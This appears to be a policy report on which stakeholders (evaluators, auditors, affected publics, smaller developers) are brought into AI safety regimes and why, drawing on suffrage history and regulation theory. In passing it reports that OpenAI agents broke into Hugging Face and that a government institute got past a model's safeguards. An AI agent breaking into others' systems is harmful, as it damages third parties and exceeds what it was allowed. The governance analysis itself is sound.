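# Which Stakeholders Are Brought into AI Safety Regimes, and in What Order

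## What an AI safety regime is and what it means to be brought into one

An AI safety regime is the set of promises, rules and checks, some voluntary and some required by law, that governs how developers manage severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The regime began with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 it consisted almost entirely of promises that a handful of these companies had made about their own conduct.

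It has since spread outwards. Legislators in Brussels and California have turned some of the promises into legal duties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have let outside researchers into internal systems. AI companies have asked members of the public for their opinions, and smaller firms have had to work out whether rules meant for the largest companies apply to them. Sometimes those already inside planned and offered the extension; at other times they gave way after outsiders, employees, courts or governments made it harder to refuse. The order matters because early arrangements tend to last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside checks on AI companies, argues that early norms on access and disclosure form a kind of "soft law" and shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically demand.

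### What developers promise

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer states which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twenty companies have promised to publish one. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and advises developers on these frameworks.

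METR compared the twelve documents and found a common structure, though some documents lack parts of it. All twelve describe safeguards against misuse of a released model, some form of oversight, and a procedure for revising the framework itself. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting a release, and eight name conditions for halting development. Only seven promise to test in a way that draws out everything a model can do, though a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look safe.

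OpenAI's framework, as METR excerpts it, shows how a threshold works. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (people with only basic technical training) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI promises safeguards even during development. The developer therefore tests the model, compares the result with the threshold, and then adds protection or stops. Laws in California and the European Union also require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority.

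### Why the developer's word is weak evidence

Under a purely voluntary framework, the developer carries out all of these steps. It picks the tests, runs them, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. It can also change the threshold. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but METR's index of these documents, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.1.

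Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting the arrangement, neither of which requires bad faith. A company racing to release a product has an incentive to find it safe, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. A close-knit team also develops blind spots, because people stop voicing doubts that their colleagues do not share. Outside readers cannot correct for either problem because they seldom learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) noted, most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the companies.

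Two episodes from the spring of 2026 illustrate this worry. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a survey about use of the model, but METR thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A reader without METR's expertise might well have taken the survey at face value. In the other episode, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards on an OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to test the final version properly. The model may have been safe to release, but only OpenAI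 was in a position to know.

Publishing everything, the obvious remedy, would create its own dangers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual objection that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The objection is reasonable, though it also benefits companies that want to keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma in terms of access and credibility. Company staff can see the evidence but have a stake in the answer, while most outsiders are disinterested but lack access. Bringing somebody into a safety regime is an attempt to get both access and credibility.

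### Evaluators and auditors

The outside bodies most often brought in for this purpose are evaluators and auditors. Evaluators test a developer's models or examine its claims about risk. Auditors check a developer's conduct against a stated standard, such as its own safety framework. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, while an auditor would check whether the company ran the pathogen test its framework promised, whether it did so on schedule, and whether the right person signed the result. The same organisation can do both jobs, but it needs access to the model for the test and access to records and staff for the audit.

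In practice, evaluation came before auditing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models" that confirm or add to claims about safety. This definition centres on the model rather than the company's conduct. METR has been careful about calling its work auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said that evaluators still needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. Brundage and colleagues concluded that, as of December 2025, auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They did, however, count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

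In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording would let a company keep its promise by having someone test its models, without anyone checking whether the company follows its own rules.

### Affected publics, smaller developers and the asymmetry between rights and duties

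Affected publics are people and organisations who bear the effects of AI systems without building or checking them. They include a hospital whose network a model attacks and a parent whose child has become dependent on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues observe that those who feel the consequences most have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. An affected organisation may also become an evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. By October, Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

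Smaller developers are those below the size or computing thresholds at which a regime's main duties apply. Laws commonly define frontier developers by the computing power they use in training. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define them by capability, and would include any developer whose general-purpose system is no more than a year behind the best. A firm that reached that level with little computing power would be a frontier developer under their definition, but might not be under a compute-based law. Some smaller firms may want a framework even if they aren't required to have one, and METR has drafted an example for what it calls "pre-frontier" AI.

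Being brought into an AI safety regime mostly gives evaluators and affected publics rights, such as seeing a test result, questioning an engineer or objecting to a plan. A smaller developer mostly takes on duties. It has to write a framework, run tests, report incidents and perhaps pay an auditor, with fewer staff than a larger developer has. Campaigners and evaluators therefore tend to press for inclusion, while a smaller developer may press just as hard to stay out.

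That claim has exceptions. Evaluators also take on obligations. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a waiting period before publication. A small developer may also gain from scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company which passes a rigorous audit would have an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries, and that without audits a careless rival can make the same safety claims at lower cost. They concede that auditing will always cost something, and they warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will pay for audits while the public stays exposed to the companies with the weakest safety practices. The interests of small firms and the affected public conflict here, because exempting a small company also removes a protection from anyone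 its model might harm. How serious that is depends on whether a small company can build a dangerous model.

### Being covered by a rule and having a say in it

A rule covers a company if it places a duty on that company, and a person if it protects them. Having a say means being able to change what the rule requires or how someone applies it. A company or person can be covered without having a say, or have a say without being covered, but people easily confuse the two when they talk about "inclusion".

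California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, shows that a party can be covered by a rule, protected by it or able to influence it without being all three. Under the text that METR quotes, a "large frontier developer" must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer is covered by the rule but still decides much of what goes into the framework, so it also has a very large say in the rule's contents. A Californian whose water supply a model might disrupt gets some protection from the law but has no say in where the threshold falls. A smaller developer that persuades legislators to raise the size limit has a say in the law, though its main duties then do not apply to that developer.

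### Five levels of inclusion

Five rights, each stronger than the last, show how fully a stakeholder has been brought into an AI safety regime. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Halden AI is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs waterworks, and an association of water companies wants to take part in the decision.

1. To be informed: Halden sends the association a summary of its test results a week before release. The association can read it and do nothing more.
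2. To be consulted: Halden asks the association what it thinks of the planned safeguards. Halden must listen, and may then ignore the answer.
3. To inspect: an engineer from the association spends a month at Halden reading the test records. She has signed an agreement that forbids her to tell anyone what she finds.
4. To publish findings: the engineer may publish her report. Halden can strike out trade secrets but cannot touch her conclusions.
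5. To compel or block a decision: Halden cannot release the model until the association confirms that the safeguards work.

The older model for a scale of this kind comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways officials involved poor residents in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes by how much power the residents had over the outcome. On the bottom two of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to "educate" or "cure" residents instead of letting them participate. Informing, consultation and placation come next. She classed all three as tokenism because residents may speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents first gain real power on the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate. They have more under delegated power and the most under citizen control.

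Being informed and being consulted are both rungs on Arnstein's ladder, and the right to compel or block belongs among her upper three. Inspecting and publishing have no rung of their own. The residents she wrote about were fighting over money, clinics and playgrounds, whereas much of a dispute about AI risk depends on evidence that only the developer holds, so the right to see that evidence and the right to talk about it each need a separate rung.

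An outside evaluator can have the right to publish its findings without the right to stop a release. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though confidential passages may be redacted, and they may challenge those redactions in public. METR holds the top tier, with access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Nothing in the terms that Reuters reported would let METR stop a release. Redactions can also limit how much an evaluator with a right to publish can disclose. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR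 shared its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

An outsider can also publish evaluations without being brought into a regime. METR's *Featured Research* marks its 2025 evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers, as having "No company involvement". Such work is useful, but it doesn't give the outsider a right to anything the developer keeps private.

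The scale measures rights, which do not always match influence. Arnstein gives examples of consultation with and without influence. At a meeting in New Haven, an official asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which one observer likened to asking "who favors motherhood". In Denver, planners had assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping, but changed their plan to setting up credit institutions after residents explained that the overpriced local stores also gave credit and cashed cheques. Arnstein also cautioned that a real ladder might have 150 rungs, that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that officials could hire poor residents at any rung, whether to use their skills or to silence them. The last caution applies to an evaluator working inside an AI company, whose position on the scale depends on what it may see, say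 and stop.

### Main dates, July 2023 to November 2026

- July 2023: seven companies make voluntary safety pledges at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- May 2024: sixteen companies, at a summit in Seoul, promise to publish frameworks; four more join later.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: California's governor signs Senate Bill 53.
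- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI reveals its part on 21 July, by the account of the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic commits itself to stronger outside assessment.
- 29 September 2026: leading developers sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
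- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that METR staff have begun to receive employee-like access.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

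## Why those inside a regime let others in

On several of those dates, companies gave outsiders a part in decisions they could have kept to themselves. Political scientists and economists have long studied why insiders share power in other settings. Governments that already run a treaty let new members join, and in the nineteenth century the rich men who held the vote in much of Europe extended it to people who later taxed them. Three explanations are relevant to AI. Insiders may admit others in stages on terms they have already fixed, they may give way to a threat, or some insiders may gain from admitting others while other insiders lose.

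None of this work is about AI. Applying it to AI developers is this report's extrapolation, and the audit calculations below use invented numbers. The explanations are still useful because they make different predictions about when outsiders are let in, and dates are easier to check than motives.

### Staged admission

By the late 1990s, researchers had written much about why states want to cooperate on trade, defence or the environment. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) studied what they called the supply side, meaning the standards a group sets for admission and how quickly and in what order it admits candidates. They argued that a group can reach deeper commitments if it starts with the states most willing to accept them and admits the others later.

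Suppose five AI developers want outside auditors to visit every member of a scheme for 100, 80, 60, 20 and 10 days a year respectively. The members vote on the rule, which settles at the median preference because a majority would reject anything higher or lower. If all five start the scheme together, the rule is 60 days. If the three that want the most auditing start it alone, the rule is 80 days, and the other two can join under that rule or stay out.

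The founders keep the extra 20 days only if newcomers cannot reopen the terms. Once all five have equal votes, the median is 60 again, because three of them prefer 60 days to 80. The founders could prevent this by requiring four of the five votes for any change. A latecomer would then have to obey the rule with little say in it.

A company that wants 20 days of auditing needs some other benefit to join a scheme that imposes 80. It would have 60 days more than it wants if it joined, compared with 20 fewer if it stayed out and had none. Membership must therefore offer something, perhaps access to government contracts, that the company values at more than 40 days of unwanted auditing. Under a 60-day rule, anything worth more than 20 days would be enough. Founders who want strict rules need either to make membership very attractive or to have a law that forces others to join. Otherwise, the 80-day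 rule binds only the companies that already wanted a lot of auditing.

If staged admission explains how a regime grew, companies should have joined in order from most to least willing, after the founders had settled the terms. This explanation does not require a scandal beforehand. Founders who planned to expand would probably have announced it early, since candidates need to know what they will have to accept. An unannounced opening during a crisis is therefore poor evidence for staged admission.

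### Concession under threat

The extension of the vote is harder to explain, because those who already had it stood to lose money by sharing it. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argued that the elite gave up its monopoly because it feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the Reform Act of 1832, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

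In the simplest form of the argument, insiders concede when *c*, the cost of the concession, is less than *p* times *L*, where *p* is the chance that refusing will bring on a serious loss and *L* is the size of that loss. Suppose that letting an outside evaluator publish its findings would cost a developer $10 million, and that a hostile law or a collapse in sales would cost it $100 million. If *p* is 5%, refusing has an expected cost of $5 million, so the developer refuses. If *p* is 30%, the expected cost is $30 million, so the developer concedes. The decision changes when *p* passes 10%, which can happen without the evaluator's case getting any stronger.

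Those in power have often extended the vote after unrest or when they feared revolution. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but members of the House of Commons saw no danger and largely opposed him. Parliament passed a reform in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Swedish Conservatives defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917 but accepted it the following year, when an economic crisis and workers' protests made revolution look possible.

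Acemoglu and Robinson use a formal model to explain why giving the poor money instead of the vote can fail to prevent a revolution. In the model, the poor can credibly threaten revolution only in some periods. The elite is willing to tax itself and give them the proceeds while the threat lasts, but the poor know it will stop once the threat passes. Giving them the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes even when they can't threaten revolution.

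The value of a promise therefore depends on how often the threat returns. Suppose a concession is worth *T* a year to outsiders, *q* is the chance that they can make a credible threat in any later year, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to next year relative to this one. The paper's equations imply that if the concession lapses whenever the threat does, it is worth *T* × (1 + β*q*/(1 − β)), while a permanent one is worth *T*/(1 − β). With *T* = 1 and β = 0.9, the temporary concession is worth 1 + 9*q* and the permanent one is worth 10.

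Suppose outsiders will back down for anything worth 5 or more. If they can expect to pose a threat in seven years out of ten, a temporary concession is worth 7.3 to them and they accept it. If they can expect to pose one in only one year out of ten, it is worth 1.9, and they hold out for a lasting right. Outsiders therefore win more when their threat is rare than when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that this may seem paradoxical. But they think it explains why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, created a welfare state without extending political power, while less organised workers in Britain and France gained the vote.

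Comparing *c* with *pL* misses this result because the comparison covers only a single moment. Just after a serious AI incident, *p* may be high, with legislators drafting bills and customers leaving. But if everyone expects attention to fade within months, *q* is low. Outsiders would then be wise to distrust an invitation that the company can withdraw, and to press for a statute or a long contract while they can. If this explanation is right, extensions should come soon after shocks, and companies should offer less as memories fade. Where campaigners are always strong, companies may keep renewing voluntary access and never have to grant a permanent right.

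Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper. Their broader theory remains influential. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) credited this line of work with helping to explain why countries adopt or fail to adopt institutions that promote growth, in its background paper for that year's economics prize.

### Division among insiders

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, questioned whether the threat of revolution was serious enough on its own to persuade the British elite to extend the vote. If the poor had gained the vote mainly to redistribute money from the rich, spending on the poor should have risen soon afterwards. Welfare spending instead fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. Local government grew from 17% of public spending in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid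 for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Lizzeri and Persico caution against overstating this evidence, since the legalisation of strikes, for example, probably raised wages.

They argue that a small electorate served many members of the elite badly, because politicians could win by buying the support of just enough voters. In their simplest example, each citizen has one unit of money and half of the citizens can vote. A public good, such as a sewer system, would use up all the money and be worth 3 to each citizen. A party that promises sewers will lose to a party that takes everyone's money and promises slightly more than 3 each to just under a third of the population, all of them voters. Those people make up almost two-thirds of the electorate, and the remaining voters get nothing.

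If everyone can vote, the same bribe reaches less than a third of the electorate, which is too few to win an election, so politicians provide the sewers instead. The voters who used to get the bribe are about as well off as before, and the voters who used to miss out gain 3. In the full model, the voters whom politicians court most eagerly lose from reform and never favour it, but a majority of the elite supports it once the public good is valuable enough. Lizzeri and Persico think this happened as British cities became more crowded. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832, and epidemics that began in the poor east of London spread to the rich west.

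This explanation does not require a threat, but Lizzeri and Persico present it as a complement to the threat of revolution and accept that pressure from below played some part.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a careful developer that wants its rivals audited too. It pays for extensive testing and loses customers to companies that make the same claims but test less. If an audit rule would cost it $2 million a year and win back $5 million in profit, it has reason to campaign for the rule, which a careless rival has reason to oppose.

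This parallel is loose. The reformers in Lizzeri and Persico's model gain because a larger electorate changes what politicians have reason to promise, whereas the careful developer gains because its competitors' costs rise. The two cases share only the idea that insiders can split, with some siding with outsiders. Public trust might be a closer equivalent to the sewers, since every developer benefits from it and any one of them could ruin it with an accident.

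If a regime lets others in because its insiders are divided, this should happen after a change in how much insiders gain from outside scrutiny, such as the arrival of large customers who refuse to buy unaudited models. We would expect companies to disagree in public beforehand, and those that expect to gain to ask for compulsory rules, because a voluntary audit would not affect their rivals.

### When insiders see change coming

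Real cases mix these motives. In 1866 Britain's Liberal government proposed a bill to relax the property restrictions on voting, and Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat it. The following year Disraeli, now in office, passed a more radical extension. Some historians see this as a bid for the new voters' support. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree, pointing out that the electorate grew by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. The Conservatives lost the 1868 election. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both parties thought reform was inevitable and wanted to shape it to their own advantage. Disraeli succeeded only in limiting the number of parliamentary seats that moved from the counties to the towns.

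An AI company that lets outsiders in before a law forces it to may be doing something similar. Anthropic's and OpenAI's invitations to outside evaluators in the months after the July 2026 break-in may be examples. Such an offer can be both a concession and a deliberate choice, since pressure may explain its timing while the company's own plans explain what it contains.

Different groups can also get in for different reasons. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of suffrage across the world, concludes that poorer classes gained the vote because they posed a revolutionary threat, while women seem to have gained it for electoral reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson also explain women's suffrage separately, but attribute it mostly to changing social values. Evaluators, people harmed by AI and small firms differ from one another at least as much as these groups did, so they may not all get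 in for the same reason.

### Where the comparison with voting fails

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote went to the people who could have revolted. In AI, the people who create the pressure may not be the ones who are let in. An evaluation nonprofit can do little harm to a developer by itself. The danger comes from legislators, courts, customers and the developer's own employees, and admitting someone respectable may be enough to satisfy them. A company can therefore respond to public anger by inviting technical experts in while giving nothing to the people its models have harmed.

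The vote also gave people more power than most outsiders have in an AI company. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote to a group too small to change the majority would have no value as a commitment, since the elite would still set taxes. An evaluator that can inspect and publish but cannot stop a release is in a similar position, because the company still decides. The right to publish has some value, though, since publication makes a bad decision more damaging to the company.

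Lasting rights may be rarer in AI, too. The model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back, because excluding new voters becomes harder once they have formed parties. That is a strong assumption even for voting. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, but restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men two years later. A company could end an informal arrangement with an evaluator far more easily. A statute is harder to undo than such an arrangement, though legislators can amend or repeal it.

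Another difference is that revolutionaries could deny the gains of a revolution to anyone who didn't take part. Acemoglu and Robinson use this point to set aside the free-rider problem, in which each person leaves the work to others. Affected publics do face that problem, because nobody can exclude bystanders from the benefits of safer AI, so they may pose a weaker threat than one would expect from their numbers.

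The comparison with the extension of the vote fits smaller developers worst, because entry mostly brings them duties, while few people had to be forced to accept the vote. Small firms are more like the reluctant companies in the audit scheme, which join only if membership is valuable or the law requires it.

### The reasons people give in public

People who argue about inclusion usually give public reasons rather than talking about *p* and *L*. These reasons may be sound even when the person giving them has a private interest, and they often support different rights for different people.

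A common reason for including outsiders is that they find faults insiders miss. This supports giving skilled people a right to inspect, but they wouldn't need to publish their findings, since a developer can fix a fault it hears about in private. The argument is also weaker if the outsiders have the same training and assumptions as the developer's own staff.

Credibility requires more openness. The public has little reason to trust a favorable evaluation if the evaluator needs the developer's permission to report a bad result. But a company that wants only credibility has an incentive to invite a respected evaluator and show it as little as possible.

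Some people argue that those who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. Unlike the other reasons, this one gives people with no technical expertise a claim to take part, whether or not they find any faults. But it is hard to decide who speaks for them, because millions of people may use or encounter a model, and they won't agree about what level of risk is acceptable.

Companies may also want their competitors to carry equal burdens. This is a reason to extend duties to every developer that poses a similar risk, but doing so gives affected publics no rights. The motive can also be hard to distinguish from an attempt by large companies to impose costs on small ones.

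One reason to delay letting outsiders in is confidentiality, because they might learn things that competitors would pay for. Contracts and redaction can deal with much of this problem, so confidentiality usually justifies setting conditions on access rather than refusing it. How much access outsiders get then depends largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

Security is a stronger reason to limit access. Each person who can access a model's weights or knows the details of a dangerous capability is another person a spy could bribe or trick. A developer can reduce the risk by making evaluators work on its own premises and machines. This arrangement helps with inspection but is less useful to a group that needs to show evidence to the public.

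Expertise is also scarce. Few people can judge whether a test of a model's ability to help make a biological weapon was difficult enough, and some of them work for developers. This shortage justifies starting with a few evaluators, but it is a weaker reason to put off adding more indefinitely, because people are more likely to train for a job that exists.

Part of the burden on small firms comes from their size. Suppose an audit takes 120 working days of a developer's staff time, whatever the developer's size. A firm of 20 people, each working 220 days a year, would lose almost 3% of its working time. A firm of 2,000 would lose less than 0.03%. This supports simplifying the audit for small firms or paying for it with public money.

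One way to judge a reason for delay is to ask what would end the delay. A developer that needs a secure room for evaluators can build one and give a date. If a developer cites security for years without saying what would resolve its concerns, outsiders may reasonably conclude that it is refusing access.

### A third party beside the regulator and the firm

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, made a detailed case for giving public-interest groups real power over the enforcement of rules. They begin with the relationship between a regulator and a firm, using John Scholz's example of a firm that has to reduce its sulphur pollution. If the regulator is flexible and the firm makes an honest effort, the firm spends $2 million and they remove 100 tons. If the regulator insists on the letter of the rules and the firm does no more than it must, the firm pays $3 million and removes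 only 75 tons.

Both sides do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. A firm that takes advantage of a flexible regulator pays only $1 million and removes 50 tons. A regulator that adds new demands after the firm has cooperated gets 125 tons removed, which costs the firm $4 million. If the two expect to deal with each other for long enough, the regulator can keep the firm cooperating by doing the same until the firm cheats, then punishing it until it stops.

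This flexibility creates a risk of capture, in which the regulator comes to care about the firm's interests and stops punishing it. Ayres and Braithwaite don't regard all capture as harmful, because a regulator that gives some weight to the firm's costs will be less tempted to add demands after the firm has cooperated. They worry about capture that leads the regulator to let a cheating firm carry on.

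Their remedy is "tripartism", which brings in a public-interest group as a full third party. The group can see all the information that the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In a unionised workplace, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector failed to act on a serious breach, the representative could take the firm to court. Most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines.

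A third party makes harmful capture more expensive. In the sulphur example, a cooperative firm would save $1 million by cheating a captured regulator. If winning over the regulator costs $300,000, the firm profits from capture. But if three public-interest groups can also prosecute, and each costs another $300,000 to win over, the total rises to $1.2 million, which is more than the firm would save.

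Firms can also capture public-interest groups, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the groups' position to be open to challenge. All members should be able to find out what deals their leaders have made, and rival leaders or groups should be ready to replace anyone who sells out. This matters a great deal in the simplest version of tripartism, which includes only one group. With the same numbers, capturing that group and the regulator would cost $600,000, which would still pay unless the firm expected a rival to replace the group. A zealous group might also punish a firm that is cooperating in good faith, which would destroy the benefits of flexibility.

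*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that the book's proposals underestimate the many subtle influences of interest groups and are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the groups they would empower will often be private interest groups, and they rely on competition among them to protect the public. The worry is reasonable because that competition may be weak in a field where few groups have the necessary expertise.

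Tripartism would also need changes before it could work for AI, which is not among Ayres and Braithwaite's examples. Their third party has legal rights, whereas an evaluator invited by a developer may hesitate to criticise the company that controls its access. They also warn that legal rights are not enough for groups without power or information, and suggest public funding so that weaker parties can hire technical experts. The association of water companies in the Halden example would need such help to understand the test records.

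Ayres and Braithwaite designed the system for enforcing rules that legislators and regulators have already settled, and they caution that including only one group would be too narrow when rules are being written. Many of the rules for AI are still changing, and developers write some of them in their own safety frameworks. A group that joined now would often be helping to decide what the rules should be, so by their reasoning it should not be the only group taking part.

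## Voluntary pledges among companies, from the White House in 2023 to the White House in 2026

The companies that write most of these rules first made a joint promise on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven of them to the White House. Governments ran every later round, whereas in staged admission the existing members decide whom to let in.

| Date | Run by | Companies that signed |
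| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
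| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple (joining the 2023 pledge) |
| 7 February 2025 | UK | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia (joining the May 2024 pledge) |
| 29 September 2026 | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

### The 2023 White House pledge

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House announcement. By July the White House had added Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection to make the first list of seven companies, and had consulted twenty governments about the commitments. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that month to discuss the risks of AI, but the White House did not list them among those it had consulted on the text.

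Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains the full text, which has eight commitments. The companies promised to have independent experts help with red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests done on it. The companies would choose the experts themselves, and outsiders gained no right to inspect anything.

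Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than all those then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore keep selling its existing models without testing them. The companies intended the pledge to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The original wording would have meant very little for a smaller firm, because its next model was unlikely to beat GPT-4. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the wording when eight more companies signed in September, so that the promises applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Adding companies in this case made the promise broader, because a firm well behind GPT-4 would now have to test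 its next improvement even if the result was still well behind.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, convened the second group. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the eight as industry leaders and gives no other reason for choosing them. Two are headquartered outside the United States, Cohere in Toronto and Stability AI in London. Several do not mainly develop general-purpose models; Nvidia, for example, designs chips, and Scale AI prepares training data. Apple signed the following July, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes its signature as further cementing the commitments.

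The July text also committed companies to set up or join a forum on safety standards. Within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. Wang and colleagues list these six as its members, all of them from the original seven signatories. The companies decide who joins the forum. Governments were much quicker to admit smaller and foreign developers to their pledges than the largest developers were to admit them to the forum.

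### Seoul and the first signatories outside the West

The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 brought in companies from more countries. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies, nine of which had already signed at the White House. The seven newcomers were Elon Musk's xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, welcomed "better representation across the globe", and her Korean counterpart said that no single country or company could make AI safe by itself. Naver and Samsung were probably also helped by their government's role as co-host.

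These companies agreed to more than the White House had asked for. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was looser about involving outsiders. It asked companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Companies also had to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public were involved in assessing the risks, but they could meet that requirement by stating that none were. The public therefore gained only a right to be informed, with exceptions for information that would increase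 risk or reveal commercial secrets.

Several experts who praised the pledge at the time saw it as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, thought it would provide a basis for domestic regulation.

Four companies joined late, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the UK government added them by updating a document on its website. The technology ministry did not answer the reporter's questions. Nvidia was the only large company among the four. Magic, a Californian firm, was trying to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. MiniMax and 01.AI raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

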